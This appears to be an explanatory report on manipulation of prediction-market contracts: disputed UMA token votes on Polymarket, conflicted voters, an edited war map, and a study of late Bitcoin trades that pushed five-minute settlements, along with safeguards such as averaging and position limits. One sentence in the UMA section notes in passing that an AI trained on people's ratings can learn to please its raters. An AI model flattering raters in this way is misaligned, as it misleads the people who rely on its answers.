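4. Voters must first stake their tokens, which means locking them up. They have 24 hours to submit secret votes and another 24 hours to reveal them. Each token counts as one vote.
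5. If enough tokens support one answer, it becomes the result. Stakers who voted for another answer, or did not vote, lose a small part of their stake to those who voted for the winner.

When UMA introduced the penalty in 2023, it was 0.1 percent of the stake for each wrong or missed vote, according to UMA's *DVM 2.0*. At that time, voters had to cast at least 5 million tokens in total. OpenZeppelin's audit of the system (2022) found that a proposal also needed more than half of the votes. If a vote falls short, it moves to another round.

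UMA has no independent way to tell which answer is true, so it counts a vote as wrong if it disagrees with the majority. It relies on voters choosing the truth because they expect everyone else to choose it. This usually works when the facts are clear. But the review *SoK* (2025) points out that voters may be afraid to support the truth if they can see large holders backing something else. Voters are rewarded for agreeing with each other. Similarly, an AI system trained on people's ratings can learn to please its raters.

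UMA also argues that voters have a reason to be honest, because approving a false result would reduce confidence in the system and lower the price of their tokens. Stakers have to wait a week to withdraw, so they could not easily sell before the price fell.

### The minerals-deal vote

In March 2025, traders were betting on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. The two countries had announced no agreement, but the price of "yes" rose from 9 cents to a dollar between 24 and 25 March, as CoinDesk reported in *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*. Someone had put up a $750 bond to propose "yes", and the token holders upheld the proposal.

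Suspicion fell on a large token holder. Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* says that one wallet cast about a quarter of the votes. *Governance Attack Strikes Polymarket* says that quarter came from 5 million tokens in three accounts. Another CoinDesk story, *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025), names a wallet called BornTooLate.Eth with about 1.3 million tokens. If 5 million tokens were a quarter of the vote, 1.3 million would be only 6.5 percent, so the one-quarter figure depends on linking several accounts to the same holder.

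Even a quarter of the votes could not have decided the result alone. Suppose one group has a share *b* of the votes and a fraction *f* of the remaining votes agree with it. The group's answer then receives

*b* + (1 − *b*)*f*

of the total. With *b* at 25 percent, it wins a majority only if more than a third of the other votes support it. Other people must therefore have voted "yes" too, whether because they believed it, because they had bets or because they wanted to be on the winning side.

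An anonymous user on X instead blamed negligence by Polymarket and UMA, saying that all the voters had already submitted their votes when Polymarket told them it was too early to settle the contract. It is also unclear how much anyone gained. CoinDesk found that the contract's biggest winner had made about $55,000, and it removed the phrase "governance attack" from its headline. The evidence indicates that the result was wrong, but it does not establish that a bettor arranged it.

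Polymarket agreed that the result went against its users' expectations and called it "unprecedented", but refused refunds on the grounds that the market itself had not failed. *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026) reports that Polymarket had refunded traders in another case when it disagreed with UMA's voters, so the refusal was a choice. Under UMA's rules, stakers who had voted against "yes" would also have incurred the penalty, even though Polymarket itself thought "yes" was premature.

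On 8 May 2025, UMA announced that an answer would now need 65 percent support. It also began showing Polymarket's clarifications in its voting app and warning voters to check claims for themselves. In August it began letting only 37 approved addresses propose answers, according to Yellow. To stay on the list, a proposer needs at least five proposals in the previous six months and an accuracy above 95 percent.

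The list may prevent careless proposals, but it does not affect who votes. The higher threshold is a stronger safeguard because, if everyone votes, a group with a quarter of the tokens now needs support from the holders of about 53 percent of the remaining tokens, up from a third.

It also makes a vote easier to block. In October 2025, *SoK* put the share of the five largest wallets at 45.6 percent. The other voters together had 54.4 percent, so they could not reach 65 percent without at least one of the five. The 13 largest wallets could decide a vote by themselves.

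### Voters who have bets

UMA's voters are often Polymarket's traders. In *Barron's*, Devor examined 50 randomly chosen disputes and found voters with active bets in 36. In every case they voted for the answer that would pay them. According to *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026), the *Wall Street Journal* found a voter with a direct stake in only about one dispute in five. The gap is too large to be due to chance, so the two newspapers probably covered different periods or counted stakes differently.

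People who vote the way they bet may be honest, since someone who believes the answer is "yes" has reason both to bet on it and to vote for it. Hart Lambur, UMA's founder, told *Barron's* that the conflicted votes had not changed any result. Even if he is right, a large token holder could still decide a close vote in the future.

Polymarket replied that the penalties give voters "strong financial disincentives" to vote against the facts, whatever bets they hold. But the penalties are small at the 2023 rate. A voter with a million tokens, worth about $510,000 in May 2026, would lose $510 for voting with the losing side. If the same person also held contracts that would pay $10,000 if a certain outcome won, voting for that outcome would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of winning by just over 5 percentage points.

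A fall in the token's price is a stronger deterrent. A drop of 2 percent would cost this voter $10,200, more than the contracts could pay. But one disputed result may not lower the price, and a trader with few tokens and a large bet would lose little if it did. All the UMA tokens in circulation were worth about $46 million in May 2026. Trading in one 2025 contract, on whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit, reached $237 million, according to The Defiant (2026). Trading volume overstates the amount at stake, but it shows how large bets can be relative to the value of the tokens that are supposed to keep voters honest.

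Voters can still announce their votes when voting is secret. In March 2026, traders had bet $12 million on whether Trump would talk to China's president that month. A voter with about 10 percent of the votes said on Discord, a chat service, that they would vote "yes", and the price rose as high as 96.5 cents without any fresh news of a conversation. Polymarket then stated that there was no consensus among credible reports that the two had spoken. Dozens of voters switched sides, and the contract settled as "no". Polymarket's statement apparently had more influence than the largest publicly pledged vote, although Polymarket had not cast a vote itself.

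### An insider, an outsider and a judge

An insider with editing access can change a record alone and in minutes, but the employer can disown the change, as ISW did within two days. Requiring a second person's approval before publication would prevent most such edits. Outside pressure is slower and leaves the target with evidence to take to the police. The person it harms most never agreed to settle bets. Neither did ISW, which told 404 Media that it "strenuously objects" to traders using its maps this way.

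A voter with a stake in the result needs other voters to agree, which makes the result harder to change. But once they agree, no publisher can issue a correction, because the vote is the official answer. Barring people from voting on contracts they have bet on would address the conflict of interest, but it could exclude well-informed voters, since traders often study a contract's rules more closely than anyone else. A voter known as Scout, who admitted to doing both, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the alternative to voters with a stake was "morons with no conflict of interest". A ban would also be hard to enforce, because anonymous people can vote from one wallet and bet from another.

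Kalshi decides its own disputes, and Polymarket's newer US exchange does not use UMA either. An exchange that judges its own contracts has commercial interests too, but traders at least know whom to hold responsible.

That question has reached a court in a case against the international exchange. In July 2026, two traders sued Polymarket in New York over a contract on whether Strategy, a company with large bitcoin holdings, would sell any bitcoin by the end of May (The Block, *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market*, 2026). The contract settled as "no" after a dispute, although Strategy had disclosed selling 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May. The traders accuse Polymarket of breach of contract and deceptive practices, so the court may have to decide whether the exchange is responsible for a result that it let token holders decide.

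## Five-minute Bitcoin contracts and trading at the moment of settlement

A computer program settles one of Polymarket's Bitcoin price contracts every five minutes, day and night, from a feed of market prices, so no mapmaker, reporter or vote is needed. But anyone can buy or sell Bitcoin, so a trader who holds a contract can push the price in the last few seconds before the contract settles. Dai and colleagues found strong signs that traders did this after the contracts launched on 12 February 2026. The signs largely disappeared in August, when Polymarket began settling on an average price.

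### The contract and its price feed

"Up" pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of the five minutes is at least as high as it was at the start. Otherwise "down" pays $1.

Both prices come from Chainlink, a service that supplies outside data to programs on a blockchain. Several data firms each calculate an average Bitcoin price across many exchanges, giving more weight to larger trades. Independent operators each take the median of the firms' figures, and Chainlink publishes the median of the operators' figures. When Polymarket adopted Chainlink in September 2025, CryptoSlate's *Polymarket just made Bitcoin bets settle instantly with Chainlink upgrade* described the service as "tamper-resistant".

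Medians protect well against one false figure, as they would with three thermometers around Paris, but much less when the price really moves. If Bitcoin becomes more expensive on Binance, the largest exchange, traders buy it on other exchanges and sell it on Binance until the prices are close again. A trader who moves the price on Binance therefore also moves it on the other exchanges and in the feed. This is outcome manipulation rather than source tampering, because the feed is still accurate.

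Dai and colleagues found that Binance's price was usually about 2.5 basis points (hundredths of a percent) from Chainlink's. The two prices gave the same winner in about 85 percent of five-minute periods, including every period in which Bitcoin moved by more than about 13 basis points.

A small push can be enough to change the result, because in half of all periods Bitcoin's price changed by less than 6.6 basis points, or about $46 at a price of $70,000.

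Suppose a trader holds 10,000 "up" contracts, and buying $2 million of Bitcoin in the last ten seconds would raise their chance of winning from 40 to 65 percent. The purchase would add $2,500 to the contracts' expected value. The trader will sell the Bitcoin later, probably at a slightly lower price, so the purchase is profitable on average if that loss and the fees total less than $2,500, or 12.5 basis points of the $2 million.

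### The idea in Kumar and Seppi

Praveen Kumar and Duane Seppi analysed this kind of scheme in 1992, in *Futures Manipulation with "Cash Settlement"*. When a futures contract settles in cash, nobody delivers the asset, and the loser pays the winner the difference between the agreed price and the final market price. A trader can therefore take a position in the futures and then trade the asset to move that final price.

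In Kumar and Seppi's model, futures traders without private information pay for the manipulation. The market for the asset becomes more liquid, so an order of a given size moves the price less. Market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, break even, and the asset's price remains as informative as before.

The payoff of a futures contract rises gradually with the price, but the payoff of an up-or-down contract jumps from nothing to $1 when the price reaches its opening level. A very small push to the price can therefore decide the whole payment.

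### A model of the push

Dai and colleagues adapt the idea to a prediction market. Their model has separate markets for Bitcoin and the contract, each with its own market maker. An informed trader knows Bitcoin's true value, while ordinary traders buy or sell at random. The manipulator has no information about Bitcoin's value but can trade in both markets.

The model has five stages:

1. Chance sets Bitcoin's true value at either σ above the opening price or σ below it. Only the informed trader knows which.
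2. Someone buys or sells one contract. This is the manipulator with probability *e* and an ordinary trader otherwise. Everyone sees the order, but not who placed it.
3. Someone buys or sells one unit of Bitcoin. This is the informed trader with probability π and an ordinary trader otherwise.
4. There is time for one more Bitcoin order before the close. If the manipulator traded the contract at stage 2, only she can place it, and she may choose not to. Otherwise the order comes from an informed or ordinary trader, as at stage 3.
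5. The contract settles.

Let *m* be the market's estimate of Bitcoin's value after the last order, measured from the opening price. "Up" pays $1 if

*m* + εξ > 0,

where ξ is a random number between −1 and 1. It pays nothing if the sum is negative and 50 cents if it is exactly zero. The random term represents everything the manipulator does not control, such as orders on the other exchanges. If *m* is between −ε and ε, the chance that "up" wins is ½ + *m*/(2ε). Outside that range the result is certain.

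In one of the paper's examples, σ is $1, π is 0.3 and ε is 10 cents. Say the manipulator has bought "up" for 50 cents. If the stage 3 order is a purchase, the market's estimate rises to 30 cents above the opening price, so she has already won and does nothing. If the order is a sale, the estimate falls to 30 cents below the opening price, and she will lose unless she buys Bitcoin.

If nobody suspected her, her purchase would cancel out the sale and bring the estimate back to zero. She would overpay for the Bitcoin by 30 cents, but her contract, otherwise worthless, would have a 50 percent chance of paying $1.

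But the Bitcoin market maker knows how often she takes part, so it raises its price less after a late purchase that might be hers. The more often she enters, the less her purchase raises the price. In the example, she does best by entering about 4 percent of the time. A late purchase then brings the estimate to 2.6 cents below the opening price, and "up" wins 37 percent of the time instead of 50. Her average profit is about 5 cents per contract. If she entered more than about 8 percent of the time, she would make nothing.

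She holds back in this way only because she takes account of her effect on prices. A manipulator who ignored that effect would keep entering until the profit was gone, and several competing manipulators might do the same.

The manipulator also has an unrealistic advantage in the model, because nobody else can trade in the final stage once she has entered. After an early purchase of Bitcoin, she always wins, while an ordinary holder of "up" wins only 77 percent of the time because someone may still sell. If she had the ordinary holder's odds at that point, she would lose money overall in this example. The model is therefore more useful for explaining how the scheme works than for estimating its profit.

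### Who loses, and what happens to Bitcoin trading

Ordinary buyers of the contract lose money on average even when no manipulator is present. The Bitcoin market maker is wary of every late purchase, including genuine ones, so the price recovers less often after an early sale. In the example, an ordinary buyer pays 50 cents for a contract that wins 47 percent of the time.

By my calculation from the example, the market maker on the prediction market keeps about 73 percent of the ordinary buyers' losses. A contract is worth about 48 cents on average across the manipulator and ordinary buyers, but it sells for 50. The market maker can't charge less, because people could then buy "up" and "down" together for under $1 and collect $1 for certain.

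The manipulator's profit accounts for another 7 percent, and the remaining 20 percent covers the cost of her Bitcoin trades. This split depends on the number of Bitcoin orders before the final stage being odd. If the number is even, the market maker charges more for the contract and makes no such gain.

Bitcoin trading becomes more liquid because some late orders now come from someone with no private information about Bitcoin's value. The market maker loses money when it trades with people who know more than it does, so it now offers late buyers a better price. With uninformed orders in the mix, each late order also reveals less about what Bitcoin is worth, so the closing price becomes less informative, which did not happen in Kumar and Seppi's model.

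### What changed after the launch

Nobody could trade a five-minute contract before 12 February 2026, so the launch works as a natural experiment. Dai and colleagues compared Binance trading from February to early April 2026 with trading from July to early October 2025, before Polymarket had any Bitcoin contracts of this type. They divided each five-minute period into 30 ten-second intervals and measured the net order flow in each. Net order flow is the difference between the amounts bought and sold by traders who accepted the prices on offer.

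Before the launch, the last ten seconds looked much like the rest of the period. Afterwards, net order flow in those seconds rose by about 50 percent relative to the rest of the period, and price movements were about 15 percent larger.

About a tenth of the final movement also reversed within the next ten seconds. There had been no such reversal before the launch. If the late buyers had known something about Bitcoin, the price should have stayed where they pushed it.

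Something else might have changed in February, so the researchers also compared periods after the launch with each other. Pushing the price is most useful when the result is still open. In about 6 percent of periods, "up" cost between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end. The late jump in order flow was about 3.9 times as large in these periods as in the others, and about a quarter of the price movement reversed.

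The market makers' behaviour also fits the model. In those close periods, the volume of standing orders near the current price rose by about 19 percent on Binance and fell by about 64 percent on Polymarket. Market makers on Polymarket had good reason to withdraw, since anyone buying from them might be about to push Bitcoin's price.

### Finding the suspect periods

To find the periods with the largest pushes, Dai and colleagues calculated

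push intensity = net order flow in the last 10 seconds / median net order flow in the first 25 intervals,

ignoring whether the flow was buying or selling. They labelled the top tenth as manipulated, which gave 1,613 of 16,073 periods. "Suspect" is a safer word, because this method would select a tenth of the periods even if nobody had manipulated anything.

Late order flow in the suspect periods averaged $1.7 million, compared with about $18,000 in a typical earlier interval. The measure uses no Polymarket data, yet 18.7 percent of the suspect periods were close, compared with 4.4 percent of the rest. Many suspect periods fell at night or on weekends, when an order moves the price further. This timing is weaker evidence, because quiet trading earlier in the period automatically raises the ratio.

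The pushes often changed the winner. A side that cost at least 90 cents ten seconds before the end lost 1 percent of the time in normal periods, but 34 percent of the time in suspect periods when the late orders went against it. In those suspect periods, a contract on the other side bought for 10 cents would have been worth 34 cents on average.

These figures show that late orders could decide contracts, but any large order can do that, whether the trader is manipulating the contract or reacting to news. The better evidence of motive is that the orders became larger after the launch, clustered where the result was still open, and had effects that partly faded.

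### Finding the winners

Polymarket's trades are public, so the researchers could calculate the profit of every account, or wallet. They classed a wallet as a manipulator if it had traded in at least five suspect periods and made at least $2,000 in them overall. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 qualified. Those 821 gained $8.2 million in the suspect periods, while market makers lost $0.6 million and everyone else lost $7.6 million.

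Choosing wallets by their profits is the weakest part of the study. Some of the 243,000 wallets will do well by luck, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. Every gain on a contract is someone else's loss, so removing the winners from a group leaves traders who lost money on average.

The 821 wallets roughly broke even in normal periods, which the researchers take as a sign that their advantage came from the pushes. But wallets that were only lucky in the suspect periods would also roughly break even in normal ones, because luck does not carry over. A better test would be to choose the wallets using half of the suspect periods and measure their profits in the other half. The total also depends on the cutoffs, and other reasonable choices gave between $4.1 million and $10 million.

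The $8.2 million also doesn't include the cost of pushing the price. Late order flow in the suspect periods totalled about $2.8 billion. If the winning wallets' owners had placed all of those orders, trading costs of 0.3 percent would have cancelled their gains. Large traders probably pay well below that, but the cost could still take a sizeable share of the gains.

Binance does not publish its customers' identities, so nobody has shown that the people who moved Bitcoin's price also owned the winning wallets. Elton Shehdula, head of research at the blockchain data company Allium, told Bloomberg in July that the pattern "looks real to me". He said the harder question was whether the two groups were connected.

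### Could the late orders be hedging?

Some of the late orders have an innocent explanation. A market maker who has sold "up" contracts loses if Bitcoin rises, and can offset that risk by buying Bitcoin. The purchase might push the price up and make "up" win without anyone intending it.

The timing counts against this. In suspect periods with an upward push, market makers' exposure grew steadily, to about 1,350 contracts by the last ten seconds. A market maker hedging that exposure would normally buy Bitcoin as the exposure grew. But net buying on Binance was still about zero after 215 seconds, and most of the net buying came in the last ten seconds.

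Dai and colleagues also point to the periods in which one side was almost certain to win. When "up" costs 99 cents, a small change in Bitcoin's price hardly affects the contract's value, so traders have little to hedge. Under a standard option formula, the hedge needed is about one-fifteenth of its size at 50 cents. Yet late orders overturned many results that had seemed nearly certain.

Their argument from size is less convincing. They note that a market maker with 1,350 contracts can lose only about $1,400, far too little to justify buying $1.7 million of Bitcoin. But when the result is open and ten seconds remain, a price movement of two basis points can decide the whole payment, so the textbook formula gives a very large hedge. If two basis points is the standard deviation of price changes over ten seconds, the hedge for 1,350 contracts is about $2.7 million. Few firms would trade that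 much to protect $1,400, but the size of the orders doesn't rule out hedging. The timing is a stronger argument against hedging, because market makers following the same formula would have bought several hundred thousand dollars of Bitcoin well before the end.

### Longer contracts

Polymarket had offered a fifteen-minute version since October 2025, with the same price feed and settlement rule. Dai and colleagues compared Binance trading at each quarter-hour with trading at the other five-minute marks, before and after that launch, to control for programs that trade on the quarter-hour anyway. The fifteen-minute contract raised late order flow by only about 7 percent. It had no detectable effect on the size of price movements and led to no added reversal.

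A longer contract gives Bitcoin more time to move away from its opening price. The typical distance grows with the square root of time, so it should be about 1.7 times as large after fifteen minutes as after five. If Bitcoin is close to its opening price near the end of 6 percent of five-minute contracts, the same should be true of about 3.5 percent of fifteen-minute ones. The actual figure was 3.8 percent. There are also only a third as many fifteen-minute contracts, so the number of close finishes falls from about 17 a day to fewer than 4.

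The model gives a similar result. When π is 0.3 and there is one Bitcoin order before the final stage, a push can decide the contract half the time. This falls to about 15 percent with ten orders and 7 percent with twenty.

A longer contract makes close finishes rarer, but traders still have a reason to push the price when one occurs. An appendix to the study suggests that they began to do so after February. In that period, there were 132 quarter-hours at which the fifteen-minute contract was close and the five-minute one was not. The late jump in order flow at these times was about three times as large as when neither contract was close, and more of the price movement reversed. Before February, close finishes in the fifteen-minute contract had raised late order flow by only about 27 percent, with no extra reversal.

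Traders may have learned the method on the five-minute contract and then used it on the longer one. If so, the 7 percent figure understates the risk, because it is based on the months before they learned the method.

### Averaging the last minute

The first version of the study appeared on 30 June 2026, and Bloomberg reported it on 15 July. On 30 July Polymarket announced that it would settle these contracts on an average price. The five-minute contract used a 30-second average from 7 August and a 60-second average from 14 August. According to contract terms reproduced by Orrery, the resolution source is Chainlink's 60-second Bitcoin average.

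Averaging the settlement price over 60 seconds weakens a short push, just as a daily mean weakens a short burst of heat at a weather station. A ten-second push moves the settlement price by only a sixth as much as it moves Bitcoin's price. To raise the average by 5 basis points, a trader has to raise Bitcoin's price by 30 basis points for ten seconds, or by 5 for the whole minute.

The cost rises faster than the size of the push. If $1.7 million of purchases raises the price steadily by 5 basis points and the trader later sells at the original price, the average overpayment is 2.5 basis points, or $425. If the effect on the price is proportional to the size of the order, a 30-basis-point push takes $10.2 million of purchases at an average overpayment of 15 basis points, which costs $15,300, or 36 times as much. In suspect periods with an upward push, the 821 wallets together held about 8,800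 "up" contracts on average, so even a certain win would not have covered that cost.

The results changed in line with this arithmetic. The table uses figures from Dai and colleagues to show how often the less likely side won, depending on the favourite's price and whether there was a large late push against the favourite. For August to October, they took the favourite's price 60 seconds before the end, when the averaging begins, rather than 10 seconds before.

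| Favourite's price | Feb–Apr, push against favourite | Feb–Apr, normal periods | Aug–Oct, push against favourite | Aug–Oct, normal periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 65% | 41% | 24% | 46% |
| 60–70 cents | 68% | 29% | 16% | 33% |
| 70–80 cents | 54% | 18% | 23% | 24% |
| 80–90 cents | 54% | 9% | 12% | 13% |
| 90 cents or more | 34% | 1% | 2.5% | 2% |

Late order flow was still about 13 percent above its pre-launch level, but it no longer had a detectable effect on the size of price movements and was no longer concentrated in close periods.

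The profits fell too. In the 79 days before the change, 921 wallets met the researchers' definition of a manipulator. They made $7.4 million in suspect periods, or $3,168 per period. In the 79 days from 14 August, only 323 of these wallets were still trading, and they made $8,000 in suspect periods, or about $6 per period.

Wallets chosen for their past wins would also have stopped winning if those wins had been luck, so this fall is not strong evidence by itself. The table is more convincing because it does not depend on choosing wallets.

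Another result from after the change gives a rough idea of how much luck and ordinary skill contribute. The researchers applied the same profit rule to periods with unusually large order flow over the whole last minute. The rule selected 184 wallets, which gained $1.1 million and won about as often in normal periods. Those gains are much smaller than $7.4 million, though trading in the contract had also fallen by about a third.

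The same search was meant to catch traders who had adapted by spreading their purchases over the full minute. Some order flow moved earlier, but it was not concentrated in the periods when pushing the price could have changed the winner.

Other exchanges also avoid settling on a single moment's price. CME Group, a large US futures exchange, settles its hourly contracts on an average price over the last 30 or 60 seconds. Nasdaq's yes-or-no options on its Nasdaq-100 share index use the closing auction, which combines many people's orders into one price.

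The before-and-after figures are for Bitcoin, whose price is expensive to move for a full minute because so many people trade it. Polymarket offers similar contracts on smaller cryptocurrencies such as Dogecoin. A 60-second average may protect those contracts less well, depending on how much a trader can win and how much it costs to hold the price up for a minute.

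## What the cases share, where they differ, and which safeguards worked

The right safeguard depends on what a trader can change and how cheaply, and the table compares the cases on those two points. It gives only estimates for the film contracts, because nobody traded them. Averaging largely fixed Polymarket's Bitcoin contracts, but it can't protect a contract on whether someone says a particular word during an earnings call, because there is nothing to average.

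| Case | What moved | Who could move it | Cost and possible gain | Who noticed | Payout reversed? | What is established |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film receipts, 2010 | Nothing, but the event was at risk | Distributors and cinema chains | In one estimate, $150,000 lost for each $1.25 million won | Never traded | Never traded | Untested |
| "Earrings" on Spotify | The record | Anyone able to buy false streams | Perhaps $2,600, for a profit of up to about $65,000 | A trader who had bet against the song | No, as of late July 2026 | False streams confirmed, buyer unknown |
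| Coinbase call | The event | Any speaker on the call | Free, with less than $84,000 at stake | Everyone, since Armstrong announced it | None reported | Deliberate, no sign of a bet |
| Santos's posts | The market price | Santos | A few posts, for $17,570 | The CFTC brought the case | No, but he gave up his profit | Manipulation charge, settled |
| Paris temperature | The record (suspected) | Anyone able to reach the sensor | Cost unknown; one account made $21,398 | Weather enthusiasts and a meteorologist | No | Under investigation |
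| Map of Myrnohrad | The record | Staff with editing access | A job at risk; some bets returned 33,000 percent | The mapmaker's staff, at their next review | None reported | Unauthorised edit, no bet shown |
| Times of Israel report | Nothing, because the threats failed | The reporter and his editors | Messages; $900,000 at stake, by one sender's account | The reporter | Nothing to reverse | Threats documented |
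| Minerals-deal vote | The judge (disputed) | Large token holders, with support from others | Small penalties; the biggest winner made about $55,000 | Traders who knew of no deal | Refunds refused | Result probably wrong, no plot shown |
| Five-minute Bitcoin | The event | Anyone with enough money | Trading costs; 821 accounts won $8.2 million before those costs | Researchers using public trades | None reported | Strong statistical evidence, nobody identified |

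No exchange is reported to have taken back a payout in any of these cases. Once a contract had settled, the losing traders had lost their money, even when the publisher later corrected the figure.

### What made the results easy to change

Sharp thresholds make small pushes valuable. Suppose the final value follows a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, centred exactly on the threshold. A small push of size *h* raises the chance of winning by about

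0.4*h*/*s*.

If Bitcoin's price typically varies by 2 basis points over ten seconds, a push of 1 basis point in the last ten seconds adds about 20 percentage points to the chance that a trader's contracts pay out, which is worth $2,000 to someone with 10,000 contracts. With the full five minutes left, the typical variation would be about 11 basis points and the same push would be worth only about $365, so the trader gains more by waiting.

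The results of the Paris, Spotify and Myrnohrad contracts were not close, so reversing them took a large change: several degrees of heat, half a million streams, or a false advance on a map. But traders thought the results were settled, so the contracts that eventually won cost only about 0.3 to 5 cents, and nearly all of each $1 payout was profit.

Each of the three contracts also relied on a single publication, and a brief change was enough to decide the result. The temperature had to be high for one moment, the song had to lead for one day and the intersection had to be red before one deadline. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) shows how narrow dates increase the possible winnings. In a sample of 56 contracts on Israeli attacks on Yemen in September 2025, "yes" cost an average of 10 cents when the attack had to come on a stated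 day and 43 cents when the period was longer than a week. A winning $1,000 bet would have earned $9,000 at the first price and about $1,325 at the second.

The lower price is fair to ordinary traders, because an attack on a particular day is less likely, but it greatly favours anyone who can choose the day.

The cases differ most in who could change the result. Only Santos could credibly announce his travel plans, and only a few people could edit the map. An exchange could try to keep such people out of the market, but it could not keep out everyone able to buy streams or Bitcoin.

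### Averaging and longer windows

Averaging is the safeguard with the best evidence, because Dai and colleagues could compare results before and after Polymarket changed its rule. The comparison has no control group, and news coverage of the study appeared about three weeks before the change, so some traders may have stopped placing large late orders because of the publicity. Such orders still occurred after the change, but they no longer did much to change the winner. Averaging would have that effect, whereas publicity alone would only make the orders rarer.

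Using a 60-second average adds almost no delay, since the contract still ends at the same time. But because the contract then pays on the average, it is a slightly worse hedge for someone who needs protection against Bitcoin's price at a particular instant.

Measuring over a longer period can work similarly. If false streams accounted for all of the 70 percent jump in "Earrings", the song's normal total was about 750,000 streams a day, or 22 million a month. The same false streams would have raised a monthly total by just over 2 percent. Raising the monthly total by 70 percent would have taken nearly 16 million false streams, costing about $79,000 at half a cent each. Spotify would also have had weeks to notice them.

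Nobody has tested that change on a music chart. The nearest evidence comes from the fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract, where close finishes were rarer but traders apparently still pushed the price when one occurred. A longer window also delays the result, and a monthly total does not show which song was most popular on a given day.

### Independent sources and delayed payment

Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of corrupting any one of three sources, and the chances are independent. If the contract settles on the median, the attacker needs at least two of them, and the chance of that is

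3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 percent.

If the other two sources simply copy the first, as when news sites repeat one reporter's account, the chance is still 10 percent.

The evidence for using a median of several sources as a safeguard is indirect. Readings from neighbouring weather stations exposed both jumps in Paris, but Polymarket responded by switching to another single station, so the cases don't show whether a median of stations would have worked. The Bitcoin feed used medians, which protect against tampering with a source but do little to stop traders from manipulating the outcome itself.

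Requiring several sources also limits what an exchange can offer. Many towns have only one official weather station, and only Spotify has data on how many people played a song there. Where several sources exist, the contract needs a rule for honest disagreements, such as when two careful maps show the same front line in different places.

Spotify and the Institute for the Study of War both corrected their figures within about two days, so a delay before payment would have left time for the corrections. But a delay helps only if the exchange will act on what it learns, and the published rules for these kinds of contract made little allowance for later corrections.

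A two-day wait makes little difference to traders in a monthly contract, but it would be far more disruptive for a five-minute contract, which starts 288 times a day. Someone who bets $1,000 on each five-minute period can reuse the same money if the exchange pays at once, but a one-day delay could tie up $288,000.

A delay also gives people more time to interfere with the judge. The threats against Fabian came days after the missile landed, while traders were still arguing about the result. For that kind of contract, a short review by people traders can't easily reach is probably safer than a long public dispute.

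### Limits on traders

A position limit reduces what a successful push can earn. If nobody can hold more than *L* contracts and each costs *a*, a push that costs *C* loses money even when it is certain to work, as long as

*L* < *C*/(1 − *a*).

For the "Earrings" contract, with streams costing about $2,600 and contracts costing 5 cents each, the limit *L* would have to be below about 2,700 to make the push unprofitable. Kalshi's 2024 terms for a related contract allowed $25,000 on one song, about nine times as much. When a contract depends on whether someone says a word, the cost *C* is zero apart from any penalty, so no limit above zero makes the push unprofitable.

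The only evidence here that position limits work is arithmetic of this kind. Friends can get around a limit by splitting a bet between them, and a low limit hurts honest traders, such as film companies that wanted more insurance than Cantor's proposed limit allowed.

Banning people who control the result from trading on it has worked in a few cases where the suspect was obvious. Kalshi penalised Santos and a candidate who had bet on his own campaign. These cases show that Kalshi can punish such traders, but not how many others the rule deters or misses. A ban would not have stopped Armstrong, who apparently had no bet, and an exchange can't identify in advance which stranger will buy fake streams.

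Better identity records would help enforcement. Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, reports that US exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities, and that new reporting requirements start on 29 January 2027. Such records could connect two accounts to one owner, but would not reveal a private agreement between a speaker and a friend.

The ban also removes informed traders, and some contracts have many of them. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective notes that even when one official has the final say over a military strike, others advise on it and carry it out. An exchange that excluded them all would lose useful information, though it might be information that nobody should sell.

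### Not listing the contract

Refusing to list a contract is the only safeguard that completely removes traders' motive to move the result, but it works only where the refusal applies. The US ban on film contracts, for example, did not bind Polymarket's international exchange. Nobody has measured how much betting moves elsewhere after an exchange drops a contract.

The forecast and the insurance also disappear. The CFTC's June 2026 proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*, defends event contracts as a way to insure against events that no other financial product covers. This is a good argument for contracts on, say, a change in the law that would hurt a business, but a much weaker one for contracts on how many times Elon Musk posts in a week.

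An exchange can often keep what is useful about a contract by replacing it with one on a different question. Investors would learn more from a contract on a company's quarterly revenue than from one on whether its chief executive says "blockchain", and the revenue contract would cost far more to manipulate.

### What US law requires

US exchanges may list only contracts "not readily susceptible to manipulation", but the rule doesn't specify how much manipulation should cost. A sensible reading would apply the profit condition and compare the cost of a push, *C*, with the most a trader could gain, *n*(*q* − *a*).

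Exchanges are the first to judge whether a new contract complies with the law. Since 2000, they have been able to certify this themselves and list the contract without the CFTC's approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026). Trading can start on the next business day. The law firm Katten (2026) reports that listings on supervised exchanges rose from about 1,600 a day in April 2025 to 162,000 a day in April 2026. Regulators could not examine that many one by one. The CFTC counted only about 1,600 new contracts in all of 2025, probably because exchanges often file a single template for many similar questions and the CFTC counts each template once.

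On 12 March 2026, CFTC staff issued an advisory, Letter 26-08, reminding exchanges of the requirement and of their duty to monitor trading in real time.

The proposal that followed on 10 June concerned the CFTC's separate power to ban contracts contrary to the public interest. That power covers only contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or a similar activity that the CFTC adds by rule. Under the proposal, a contract would involve one of these activities if its settlement depended on something that happens within it. For example, a contract on touchdowns in a football game would involve gaming, but one on attendance at the game would not.

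For contracts in those categories, the CFTC would weigh the risk of manipulation against benefits such as useful forecasts. It would also consider whether the settlement criteria were "clear, objective, and publicly verifiable", as quoted in WilmerHale's *10 Takeaways from the CFTC Event Contracts Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). It would probably object to sports contracts that depend on a referee's decision or one player's next action, because a single person can decide them. It was much more favourable to contracts on final scores.

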